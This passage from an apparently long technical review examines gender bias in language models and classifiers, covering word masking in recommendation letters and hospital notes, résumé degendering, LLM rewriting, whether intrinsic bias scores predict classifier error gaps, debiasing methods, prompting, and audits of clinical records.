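Ranking by differences favours common words. "Medical" ranked third among the male adjectives with scores of 0.619 for men and 0.610 for women, a gap of less than 2%. "Global" ranked only sixth among the female adjectives, although its score was twice as high for women as for men. A measure based on ratios, such as PMI, would put "global" far above "medical".

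"Identifi" looks like a shortened form of "identifier", one of the placeholders that replaced names. It was slightly more common in letters about women, so the procedure meant to hide the applicants' identities left a small clue to their gender.

The model method was SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a classifier's prediction. Suppose a letter contains only "military" and "humble". With both words hidden, a classifier gives a 0.5 probability that the applicant is a man. The probability is 0.7 with only "military" visible, 0.6 with only "humble" visible, and 0.9 with both visible. "Military" adds 0.2 on its own and 0.3 when "humble" is already visible, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.25. By the same calculation, "humble" gets 0.15. The two values add up to 0.4, the full change from 0.5 to 0.9.

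For longer texts, a word's SHAP value is its average effect over every order in which the words could be revealed. There are too many orders to try, so software estimates the values. Alexander and colleagues averaged each word's values over the letters and ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times. Words linked to women included "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children", while those linked to men included "military", "combat", "humble" and "respectful".

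They took the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender from each method, masked them in the letters and retrained three classifiers. These are DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), RoBERTa and Llama 2, a model that predicts the next word. The F-scores are averages of the score for women and the score for men:

| Letters | DistilBERT accuracy / F-score | RoBERTa accuracy / F-score | Llama 2 accuracy / F-score |
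|---|---|---|---|
| Openly gendered words replaced | 0.633 / 0.577 | 0.610 / 0.553 | 0.612 / 0.561 |
| SHAP words also masked | 0.597 / 0.550 | 0.585 / 0.550 | 0.690 / 0.408 |
| TF-IDF words also masked | 0.610 / 0.563 | 0.555 / 0.530 | 0.685 / 0.407 |

Alexander and colleagues describe an accuracy of 63% as well above chance. It is better than a coin toss but lower than the 69% a program would get by always answering "male", since 69% of the letters are about men. The F-score is more informative here. Always answering "male" gives 0.41, and guessing at random in the right proportions gives about 0.50, so DistilBERT's 0.577 suggests a weak gender signal. Its published results imply a Matthews coefficient of about 0.14, slightly lower than in the trimmed hospital notes.

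Masking either set of words lowered Llama 2's F-score by about 15 points, but its accuracy and F-score then almost exactly matched those of a program that always answers "male". The model had stopped distinguishing between the letters, so the drop doesn't measure how much signal the masked words contained.

Neither method of choosing words was consistently better. Masking the SHAP words lowered DistilBERT's F-score more, while masking the TF-IDF words lowered RoBERTa's more. These differences could be due to chance, because the test set had only about 900 letters, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about three percentage points. Both methods also chose words using the whole collection, as in the hospital study.

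The two methods sometimes disagreed about a word's direction. For ten TF-IDF words, the researchers counted how often masking the word changed DistilBERT's prediction. "Support", "research" and "leadership" are more common in letters about women, but masking them changed predictions from male to female more often than the reverse, so they had been pushing the model towards "male". "Rotation" showed the opposite pattern. Some of the counts are small (for "leadership", nine changes in one direction and three in the other), but a classifier can also use a word differently in different contexts, so "research" may suggest a man in one kind of letter even if it is more common in letters about women overall.

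Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that masking words like "military" and "humanitarian" can also hide applicants' good qualities and important experiences. They had no data on which applicants the programme accepted, so their results don't show whether the gendered words affected anyone's chances.

### Clues that deletion misses

Deletion is good at removing dataset-specific proxies. Few people would think to put "flomax" on a list of gendered words, but word counts from the hospital notes easily identify it. Clues that depend on several words are harder to remove. Alexander and colleagues sorted the sentences in their letters into 251 topics and trained a classifier only on which topics each letter covered. Its F-score was 0.55, close to DistilBERT's 0.577. Deleting "children" from a letter would not remove the topic if the letter still described work in a paediatric ward.

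Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, show that the gender signal detected in résumés depends heavily on the classifier used. They matched 174,000 men's résumés with women's résumés that had similar skills, experience and education. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's résumé. A classifier that guesses at random would score 0.5.

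| Removed from the résumés | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Gendered words and hobbies as well | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| 1,000 more features | BigBird | 0.78 |
| 10,000 more features | BigBird | 0.72 |
| 40,000 more features | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird, a BERT-like model for long documents, found more gender signal in the same text than the word counts did, probably in part because it can use phrases and context. Two of its strongest clues for women were "hopper" and "grace", presumably from the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. Anyone testing whether a text still reveals gender should therefore use a classifier at least as capable as the one that will make the decisions.

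The additional features came from BigBird's SHAP values. The researchers could remove them until the AUROC fell to about 0.7 without harming a second model that predicted which applicants got a callback. Beyond that point the second model got worse, and hiding gender almost completely made it useless. (Using a published "debiased" set of word embeddings instead lowered the AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.67.)

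These figures probably overstate how well deletion works, because Parasurama and Sedoc removed the additional features only from the test résumés and didn't retrain BigBird on the shortened text. The n2c2 experiment shows that a model can learn to use other clues once the obvious ones are gone.

Deleting gendered words also leaves in place the associations a model learned in pretraining. If "nurse" is equally common in notes about women and men, it stays in the text, and a classifier built on BERT could still treat notes about a male nurse more like notes about a woman.

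### Rewriting the text with a language model

Deleting words produces broken sentences, which matters if people will also read the text. A language model can instead rewrite a passage to hide a personal detail and keep the rest. In *Beyond PII* (2025), ChatGPT hid such details better than human participants did and stayed closer to the original meaning. People often changed the phrasing but left the revealing clue. The examples concerned details such as occupation and location, so the result may not apply to gender, which can affect much more of a text.

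Other developers train a model to rewrite the text. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that rewrites biased Chinese sentences and tries to preserve their meaning. The model is trained to remove bias rather than all signs of gender, so it could leave a sentence like "She is a capable engineer" unchanged.

Rewriting can also introduce gender. In *ProText*, Kotek and Sonnenberg (2026) tested two models on summarising and rewriting English texts and found systematic gender bias, particularly when the original gave no explicit clue to gender. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers of author gender labelled texts "male" more often after a language model had rewritten them. The effect was small and involved the writer's gender, not that of the person described, but it shows that rewriting can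 shift gender cues in one direction instead of removing them.

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of added signal. They paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names, half of them female. Each language model wrote 1,200 résumés, one for each pair. Because every profile appeared with both male and female names, any difference between the two sets of résumés came from how the models responded to the names.

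The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. For example, they changed both "Fachmann" (male specialist) and "Fachfrau" (female specialist) to "Fach-mann/-frau". A simple classifier based on word counts still identified the gender of the original name for 82.5% of résumés by GPT-4o mini, 87.7% by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% by Qwen 3 8B, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers kept all résumés from the same profile together in either the training or the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising profiles.

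Much of the signal came from the word "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral term for a specialist. All three models used it more in résumés with female names. For men, GPT-4o mini more often used the gendered form, so the neutralised "Fach-mann/-frau" became a clue that the applicant was a man. Replacing all three forms with "Fachkraft" would remove this clue, though the classifier might find others. Leininger and colleagues recommend leaving the name out of the prompt so that the model cannot respond to it.

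### Hiding gender and equalising errors

The studies above mostly measure whether a classifier can still predict gender. Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, also measured the gap in errors between girls and boys. They trained classifiers on notes from an American children's hospital to predict which children would later be diagnosed with anxiety. Across five age groups, the share of children with anxiety whom the classifiers missed was 9 percentage points higher among girls than among boys.

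The researchers tried two changes to the training notes. One replaced names with labels such as "person1" and pronouns with neutral ones. The other removed the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive words, according to TF-IDF. This table gives the share of girls missed minus the share of boys missed, in percentage points:

| Age at diagnosis | Original notes | Names and pronouns neutralised | Less informative sentences removed |
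|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| 12 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| 15 | 13 | 10 | 7 |

Neutralising names and pronouns made the average gap about one point larger, while removing sentences reduced it by 27%. Removing the same number of sentences at random had no consistent effect. But each test set had only about 850 to 1,280 children, so many of the changes within an age group could be due to chance.

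The gap can also shrink without the classifier getting better for girls. At age 5, removing sentences barely changed the share of girls missed, from 37% to 36%, but the share of boys missed rose from 24% to 34%. At age 8, the classifier missed fewer children of both genders but raised many more false alarms. Among boys without anxiety, the false alarm rate rose from 14% to 44%.

The researchers changed only the training notes and tested the classifiers on unaltered ones, so the experiment does not fully test hiding gender. Other differences between the boys' and girls' notes may explain why neutral pronouns didn't help. The boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average and came more often from specialist departments such as neurology, while the girls' came mostly from general, developmental and behavioural paediatrics. If the classifiers miss more girls because of these differences,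 replacing "she" with "they" would not correct the cause.

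## Whether a model's bias score predicts what a classifier does

A model's bias score can predict the errors of a system built on it well, but mainly when both depend on the same words. Editing the model to lower its score often changes a classifier's errors very little, because the classifier can relearn the same gender differences during fine-tuning. Yet of 36 papers on reducing bias that Orgad and Belinkov reviewed, about a third measured bias only in the model's internal representations.

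### Embedding scores and error gaps

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier research confirming that a model's bias score predicts what a classifier does. To test this, they needed many sets of embeddings with different amounts of bias. They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, a similar method that also uses fragments of each word's spelling, and varied the bias in two ways. The first method removed some stereotyped sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", from the training text. The second adjusted the finished embeddings by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst". They also ran both methods in reverse to make the embeddings more biased.

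For each version, they calculated the WEAT score and trained an application on the embeddings. One application identified which person "he" or "she" referred to, and they compared its performance on the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences of the WinoBias benchmark. The other detected hate speech on Twitter, and they compared its performance on tweets about men and tweets about women.

For pronoun resolution, the WEAT score had a moderate positive correlation with the error gap when the embeddings came from word2vec, and no significant correlation when they came from fastText. For English hate speech detection, there was no overall correlation. For recall alone (the share of true cases found), the correlation was positive when the embeddings were adjusted and negative when the training text was altered. A Spanish version of the hate speech test also showed no positive correlation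 for gender.

Changing the embedding method could reverse a gap. Before any adjustment, the English hate speech detector's precision with fastText was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for those targeting women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

One possible reason for the weak correlations is that the scores and the applications tested different stereotypes. The WEAT lists covered subjects such as careers, family, maths and art, while Winobias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. Embeddings could lose the association between men and maths but keep the one between men and "physician". Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with words taken from the application's own data. For Winobias, these were its occupations and pronouns. For hate speech,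 they used PMI to find words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about each gender, then picked from the results by hand. These are the correlations across 45 versions of the embeddings:

| Application and embeddings | WEAT with its standard words | WEAT with words from the application's data |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, word2vec | −0.16 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Pronoun resolution, fastText | −0.22 to −0.08 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
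| Hate speech, word2vec | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.11 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, fastText | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.21 |

Matching the words made a large difference for pronoun resolution. A better score may not explain all of that difference, because Katô and Miyao also changed which words they adjusted in the embeddings. With the standard lists, they altered words about careers and school subjects, which may hardly have affected "physician". They altered the occupations themselves when they used the matched lists, so both the score and the application's results were more likely to change.

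A system can also be biased when its embeddings have a bias score of zero, even if bias scores and system behavior are strongly correlated. Embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced a pronoun system whose F-score was about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences. The system could have learned the remaining bias from its own unbalanced training text.

Hate speech is harder to predict from word associations. If the embeddings link men with hateful words, a detector should flag more tweets about men. Recall for those tweets would rise because the detector would catch more of the real hate speech, and precision would fall because it would also flag more harmless tweets. The correlations in the last column have the expected signs, but only the largest, 0.33 for recall, is statistically significant. Katô and Miyao point out that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech,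 so the detector has to use more than the words in the score.

Pronoun resolution is an unusually favourable case for predicting behaviour from a WEAT score, because a system deciding whether "he" refers to the physician or the secretary can use almost exactly the association that WEAT measures. A classifier that looks for atrial fibrillation in hospital notes can use far more information, so I expect it to behave more like the hate speech detector.

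### The data behind the score

A bias score depends on the text used to calculate it as well as on the words. Orgad and Belinkov examined classifiers that predict occupations from online biographies. Some were trained on the original biographies, and others on versions with balanced genders or without words like "she". They measured how easily a probe could extract gender from each classifier's internal representations, and compared this with a measure of whether the classifier's predictions were equally reliable for women and men.

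When the probe used the biographies, r² was 0.567, so the internal measure accounted for more than half of the variation in the classifier-level measure. Changing only the probe's text, from biographies to Winobias sentences, lowered r² to 0.025. The researchers probed the models after fine-tuning, so even the stronger result does not show that a pretrained model's bias score predicts what a classifier built from it will do.

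Two bias scores for the same model can also disagree too much for both to be good predictors. For example, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found a correlation of 0.33 between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. If a classifier's error gap followed one of these scores perfectly, a researcher who used the other would conclude that the model's bias hardly affected the gap.

### People described and people who write

A system can treat women unfairly in how it handles text about them or in how well it works for them as users. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that scores based on word associations are not necessarily connected to how well a system works for different users. They imagine a country with four regions, where people from the south often use the word "northern" when they complain, so a program that classifies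 sentences as positive or negative learns a biased association between "northern" and negative sentiment.

Removing the association doesn't help northerners as users, because in this example they never use the word "northern", and it makes the program worse at recognising southerners' complaints. It would help northerners only if they used the word more than other people did, or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call the idea that groups do this the in-group affinity assumption, and they cite research in which people often talk more about other groups than about their own. For example, names of male pop stars were among the best clues that a Chinese social media user was a young woman.

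They also compared 13 models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA families. For each model, they calculated three association scores and the gap between how well it predicted the words women had chosen to fill blanks in sentences and how well it predicted the words men had chosen. RoBERTa Base had the fourth-largest log probability bias score but the smallest gap on one of the two performance measures. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between the size of that score and the size of the gap in first-choice accuracy is about −0.04. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.58 to 0.52, so the data are also compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

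This result doesn't apply directly to hospital notes, where doctors write the text and the concern is bias against patients. But part of the argument still applies. Changing what a model associates with a word can affect only texts that contain that word or something the model treats similarly. For example, weakening the link between "nurse" and women will do little to change how a classifier treats a woman whose notes never mention her job.

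The debate continues with newer models. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) states that the two kinds of measure are not always correlated, and suggests that classifier-level measures may better predict harm in a specific task.

### Projection debiasing

If a bias score did measure the cause of unequal errors, lowering it should make the errors more equal. Projection debiasing is one of the simplest ways to lower it. It finds the direction in the embeddings that separates female words from male ones and subtracts each word's component along that direction:

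new embedding = w − (w · v) v,

where w is the original embedding and v is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. In the earlier two-number example, "nurse" was at (0.28, 0.96) and its projection on the direction from "he" to "she" was 0.48. Subtracting this moves "nurse" to (0.62, 0.62), where its cosine with both pronouns is 0.99. Any score that compares its similarity to "she" and "he" is now zero.

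Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that this sort of procedure mostly hides the bias. They examined two debiasing methods and showed that one could still recover gender information from the distances between supposedly neutral words. Here is an invented example with three numbers, where the first is the gender direction:

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.9, 0.1) |
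| receptionist | (0.4, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) |
| mechanic | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.9) | (0, 0.1, 0.9) |
| carpenter | (−0.4, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.2, 0.8) |

After the subtraction, none of the four words leans towards either gender, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "mechanic". Anyone who knows that "nurse" used to lean female can therefore guess that "receptionist" did too. A classifier can make the same inference if a few such words follow a gender pattern in its training data.

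Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided projection in their experiments because it leaves each word with the same neighbours, so they expected it to lower WEAT scores without changing an application's bias.

### Predicting occupations from biographies

The most direct test of whether a model's bias carries over to a classifier uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues built it by searching web pages for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They removed this opening sentence and had the classifier predict the occupation from the rest. For example, the classifier might have to predict "nurse" from a biography that mentions years of experience in patient support and education.

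They trained each type of classifier twice, once on the full text and once on "scrubbed" text without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mrs". This table gives the correlation, across the 28 occupations, between the share of women and the gap in true positive rates:

| Classifier | Full text | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
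| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Scrubbing narrowed the gaps without lowering overall accuracy, but the classifiers still tended to miss women in occupations with few women. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare this to orchestra auditions behind a curtain, where the sound of a player's shoes can still reveal their gender.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) used the scrubbed biographies to compare the influence of a pretrained model with that of the fine-tuning text. They measured bias in RoBERTa with the log probability score for each occupation, then fine-tuned the model and measured the ratio of women's true positive rate to men's. Without any intervention, the two measures correlated at 0.43 across occupations, so the score accounted for only about 18% of the variation in the ratio.

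They then changed one part of the process at a time. In one version, they replaced the pretrained model's weights with random numbers, so the classifier learned everything from the biographies. In others, they applied a form of projection debiasing called SentDebias at various strengths. They also balanced the fine-tuning data by removing biographies of the more common gender in each occupation. The last column shows how closely each classifier's gaps followed those of the ordinary one:

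| Change | Where it applies | Correlation with the original gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights instead of pretraining | Model | 0.93 |
| SentDebias at 50 times its normal strength | Model | 0.96 |
| Equal numbers of women and men in each occupation | Fine-tuning data | 0.94 |

The sizes of the gaps also hardly changed. A high correlation alone wouldn't rule out an improvement, since halving every gap would leave the correlation at 1. SentDebias lowered the model's own bias score as intended, but the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. Pretraining did raise the classifier's overall accuracy, from 80.4% with random weights to 86.3%.

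To estimate the influence of each source, Steed and colleagues fitted the regression

log(women's rate / men's rate) = b₀ + b₁ × model's bias score + b₂ × share of women in the data,

with adjustments for the version of the model and the test sentence. An occupation with a share of women 10 percentage points higher had a ratio about 6.5% higher. By this estimate, the ratio in an occupation with 60% women would be about 29% higher than in one with 20%. Reducing the model's bias score by 0.3, roughly what debiasing achieved for "nurse", went with a change of only 0.5%, and that change was in the opposite direction from the one the bias-transfer idea predicts.

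The regression is less conclusive than its 6,020 rows make it look, because they repeat the same 28 occupations across many versions of the model and several test sentences. The share of women in the biographies also probably resembles the share in the pretraining corpus, so the two influences are hard to separate. The classifier with random weights is stronger evidence because it reproduced nearly the same gaps without being trained on the pretraining corpus.

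### Two sources of the same bias

That experiment shows that the gaps can arise without pretraining. Pretraining may still have had an effect, because the biographies and the pretraining corpus may each contain enough of the same stereotypes to produce the gaps. If so, cleaning only one of them would do little to reduce the gaps.

Steed and colleagues' other task supports this interpretation. They trained classifiers to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages and measured false alarms for 50 words describing identity groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim". They then deleted all comments that mentioned these words from the fine-tuning data. When the classifier started from a pretrained model, the false-alarm rates before and after the deletion had a correlation of 0.93. When it started from random weights, the correlation was 0.09. The pretrained model had presumably already learned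 how people use those words online, so deleting the comments didn't remove the words' association with toxicity.

But the fine-tuning data could also produce the bias by itself. Even a few mentions of a word like "gay" in that data gave the classifier with random weights the same bias as the pretrained one. A developer who tests only one intervention could therefore conclude that neither source matters, even though either one is enough to cause the bias.

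Balancing the biographies may have failed because it equalises the number of female and male surgeons without changing how their biographies describe them. If women surgeons more often write about teaching or children's medicine, the classifier may still confuse them with people in other occupations. The share of women is only a rough stand-in for these differences, which may be why it predicts the gaps well but changing it doesn't remove them.

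Some attempts to debias a model before fine-tuning have failed, but *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) reports that a different method can make the later classifier less biased. Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on one task with a training objective meant to reduce bias, then replaced its classification layer and fine-tuned it on a second task in the ordinary way. Their experiments covered hate speech, toxicity, pronoun resolution and occupations in biographies. Steed and colleagues see this as compatible with their own results, since it also suggests that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

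Another option is to address indirect clues during fine-tuning. *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that targets words that act as proxies for identity words, not only the identity words themselves. It worked better than deleting identity words alone and was competitive with two methods that erase information about a group from a model's representations.

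Projection debiasing removes the average tilt of words towards "she" or "he", which may be useful if an application compares embeddings directly. But it leaves related words close together, and it can't remove an association that a classifier later learns from its own data. For example, a classifier fine-tuned on hospital notes could learn that "flomax" indicates a man, even if the word was neutral in the original model. Debiasing also can't correct for notes that contain less useful information about one group, as may have happened with the girls in the anxiety study.

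### Classifiers made by prompting

Prompting a model to classify text doesn't change its weights, whereas fine-tuning can overwrite its associations or add new ones. One would therefore expect the model's own bias to matter more with prompting than with fine-tuning. *Bias after Prompting* tested this with Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models on 3,160 Winobias sentences.

The study uses the same bias measure before and after prompting. For each of 40 occupations, it subtracts how often the model chooses that occupation for "she" from how often it chooses it for "he". It then averages the sizes of these differences, ignoring their direction. "Before prompting" means comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two occupations as continuations of the text. "After" means asking a multiple-choice question, with or without solved examples:

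| Model | Before prompting | Question alone | Question with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

(The table omits Mistral 7B because its published results for the question alone are identical to those of Llama 3 8B in every column, apparently by mistake.)

In every model, an occupation's bias before prompting correlated with its bias afterwards at 0.94 or more. So the most male-leaning occupations stayed the most male-leaning, even though the average bias of Llama 3 70B fell by more than half.

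Most of the improvement in Llama 3 8B came from sentences whose grammar makes the answer clear. On these, its average bias fell from 27.7 to 7.3 when it got the question alone. On ambiguous sentences, where the pronoun could refer to either person, average bias rose slightly, from 46.0 to 48.7. The prompt apparently helped the model use evidence in the sentence, but the model still relied on stereotypes when there was none. If the same happens in medicine, prompted classifiers could look fair on clear cases and still treat women and men differently when the notes are inconclusive.

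This prediction is much easier than the ones above, because the two measurements use the same sentences, weights and formula and differ mainly in how the researchers posed the question. A high correlation shows that a model's occupational stereotypes persist when the question format changes, but not that a score based on occupations would predict a prompted model's errors in diagnosing heart disease. The study makes no causal claim. For other characteristics, the lowest correlations on a question-answering test ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

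Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, also left the pattern mostly intact. In Mistral 7B, it lowered the average bias from 40.9 to 34.1, but the correlation across occupations was 0.99.

With no fine-tuning data to clean, developers often try to reduce bias through the prompt itself. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Change to the prompt | Average bias | Correlation with bias before prompting | Accuracy |
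|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| An instruction meant to reduce bias | 25.8 | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Asking for an explanation of stereotypes first | 29.0 | 0.97 | 94.0% |
| Asking first with neutral placeholders, then with the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| Stating that most people in an occupation are of the less stereotypical gender | 9.3 | −0.47 | 96.0% |
| Stating that all of them are | 18.1 | −0.62 | 87.9% |

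Ordinary instructions barely helped. Placeholders worked much better, though they lowered accuracy somewhat. They didn't have the same effect on other models, where the correlation was still 0.95 (Mistral) and 0.93 (Falcon). The counter-stereotypes reduced the average bias partly by reversing its direction, which is why the correlations are negative. Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" had almost no effect, so the content of the counter-stereotypes mattered.

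Using counter-stereotypes in medicine would be risky. Telling a model that most flutists are men does little harm in a test about pronouns, but saying the same of people with hypothyroidism would give it false information about the disease.

The researchers also varied the solved examples, which act as a very small set of training data. When they gave Llama 3 8B 100 counter-stereotyped examples, chosen to include more of the occupations on which it was most biased, its average bias fell to 15.1, but the correlation with its original bias was still 0.91. The figures could be quite different for a current model, because all these models date from 2023 or 2024 and far more capable ones are now available. Llama 3 70B was the least biased of the four, and the researchers suggest that better reasoning may make debiasing prompts more effective.

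## Audits of clinical models

A patient's sex often matters to medical decisions, so a clinical system that ignored it completely would make mistakes. "Hypothyroidism" and "flomax" rank among the most gendered words in hospital notes mostly because illness rates differ between men and women, and removing gendered words may have left one classifier without useful information about urinary tract infections. An auditor checking a clinical system for unequal treatment first has to decide which gender differences are medical information and which are faults in care or record-keeping.

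### Medical information or a fault

A reasonable test is whether a difference reflects anatomy or how common a condition is in each sex, or whether women and men with the same findings get different treatment. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, had seven open models write 1,000 synthetic patient records for each of 20 diseases. In the United States, about 52% of people with high blood pressure are men, but 95.7% of the patients Llama 2 13B invented for that disease were men. About 76% of people with multiple sclerosis are women, but 97.3% of the patients Qwen 14B invented for it were women. The models tested on the Pile also had disease associations that differed from real disease rates.

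The male lean for high blood pressure is not justified, because the condition is almost equally common in men and women, so sex should make almost no difference at any stage of diagnosis. The female lean for multiple sclerosis is partly justified. Assuming equal numbers of women and men in the population, the disease is about 3.1 times as common in women. If early symptoms give a man a 5% chance of having it, and the symptoms are equally informative in both sexes, a woman with the same symptoms has about a 14% chance, which is a good reason to investigate her sooner. But if a scan raises the man's chance to 95%, the same evidence puts the woman's at about 98%, which leaves little reason to treat them differently.

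Prevalence figures can themselves be biased, because they mostly count people whom doctors have diagnosed. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes that doctors have historically underdiagnosed anorexia in men. A model that matched the recorded rates could repeat that mistake.

Medical information can also lead a model to make errors. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a model that rated the same symptoms as less urgent in women because it attributed them to a condition associated with women. In one case the condition was idiopathic intracranial hypertension (raised pressure inside the skull), a well-known cause of headaches and visual problems in young women. Doctors should consider this diagnosis, but it doesn't justify lowering the urgency.

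### Emotion and the body in caregivers' notes

Differences in care can appear in the notes before anyone trains a model on them. Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, analysed 1.85 million notes from MIMIC-III, the same database that Minot and colleagues used. Doctors, nurses and other staff wrote the notes. A program called LIWC sorted words into categories, such as emotion and the body, and calculated each category's share of a note. A statistical model then adjusted for ethnicity, diagnosis, and repeated notes about the same patient or by the same caregiver:

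| Category | Notes about men | Notes about women | Variation explained by gender and ethnicity together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 2.13% | 2.15% | 0.006% |
| Negative emotion | 1.39% | 1.41% | 0.017% |
| The body | 1.90% | 1.86% | 0.030% |
| Impersonal pronouns, such as "it" | 0.70% | 0.71% | 0.002% |
| Reasoning, such as "perhaps" | 4.63% | 4.67% | 0.056% |

The differences fit the stereotype that women are more emotional, and all are statistically significant, but they are tiny. The average note has 271 words, so every 18 notes about women contain roughly one extra negative emotion word, and every nine contain roughly one fewer body word. Of the 50 most frequent content words for each gender, 48 are the same.

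The categories also fit medical writing poorly. LIWC counts "pain" and "grimacing" as negative emotion, so a nurse who records a symptom raises the negative emotion score. It counts "lead" as a reasoning word even in electrocardiogram reports, where it means a recording from the electrodes.

Adjusting for diagnosis makes this a fairer comparison than a raw count, but patients with the same diagnosis can still differ in how ill or frightened they are. Markowitz acknowledges that caregivers may be mirroring how patients express themselves, but argues that this would still be bias because doctors are supposed to be objective. That seems too strict, since it is accurate to record that a frightened patient is frightened. It would be biased to record fear in women and ignore it in men, or to write about a woman's fear instead of her symptoms. We can't tell from these word counts whether either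 happened.

### Stigmatising language and misgendering

Human readers can judge some things that counting misses. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, labelled 754 notes from MIMIC-IV by hand. Of these, 366 were about "gender-expansive" patients, a term that includes transgender and nonbinary people, and 388 were about other patients. The readers looked for misgendering and for language that questioned a patient's credibility, presented them as uncooperative, or described them in negative terms.

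Stigmatising language appeared in 62.3% of the notes about gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of the notes about other patients. Among the notes about gender-expansive patients, 41.5% contained misgendering and 41.8% contained other stigmatising language. After adjustment for age, race and language, the odds of stigmatising language were 4.87 times as high for gender-expansive patients as for other patients (95% confidence interval 3.54 to 6.70), or 2.12 times as high when misgendering was excluded (1.54 to 2.91).

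Under the labelling rules, readers didn't count necessary references to anatomy as misgendering unless the note also used the wrong gender label or dismissed the patient's identity. Recording a trans man's hysterectomy would therefore not count as misgendering, but calling him "she" would.

The researchers found the gender-expansive patients by searching for words such as "transgender", so the sample over-represents notes that discuss gender openly. They also didn't adjust for diagnosis. If more of these patients were in hospital for a psychiatric crisis, for example, descriptions such as "agitated" could be more common as a result. Differences in diagnosis would less easily explain misgendering.

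They also tested classifiers that detect stigmatising language automatically. One classifier's false alarm rate differed by 15.8 percentage points between the two groups of patients. Using a separate decision threshold for each group reduced the gap to 6.7 points, and accuracy stayed around 83%. But the test set had only about 28 notes on gender-expansive patients without stigmatising language, so classifying a single note differently changes that group's false alarm rate by more than three points.

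### A language model trained on the notes

*Hurtful Words* followed gender differences from hospital notes into a language model and then into its predictions. The researchers started with SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on MIMIC-III notes. They measured both versions with the log probability bias score, using sentences adapted from real notes. This table gives the average score for male words minus the average for female words, so positive numbers mean a male lean:

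| Topic | Men among patients whose notes mention it | SciBERT | After training on the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | −0.19 | 1.86 |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | −0.13 | 0.62 |
| Addiction | 57.4% | −0.11 | 0.54 |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | −0.15 | 1.07 |
| High blood pressure | 55.8% | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 51.9% | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.25 | 0.35 |

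Before the extra training, the difference was statistically significant for two of the eight topics, heart disease and mental illness. Afterwards it was significant for every topic except painkillers. Each topic had between 256 and 18,000 similar sentences, so even a small difference could be significant, but the shift towards men was large.

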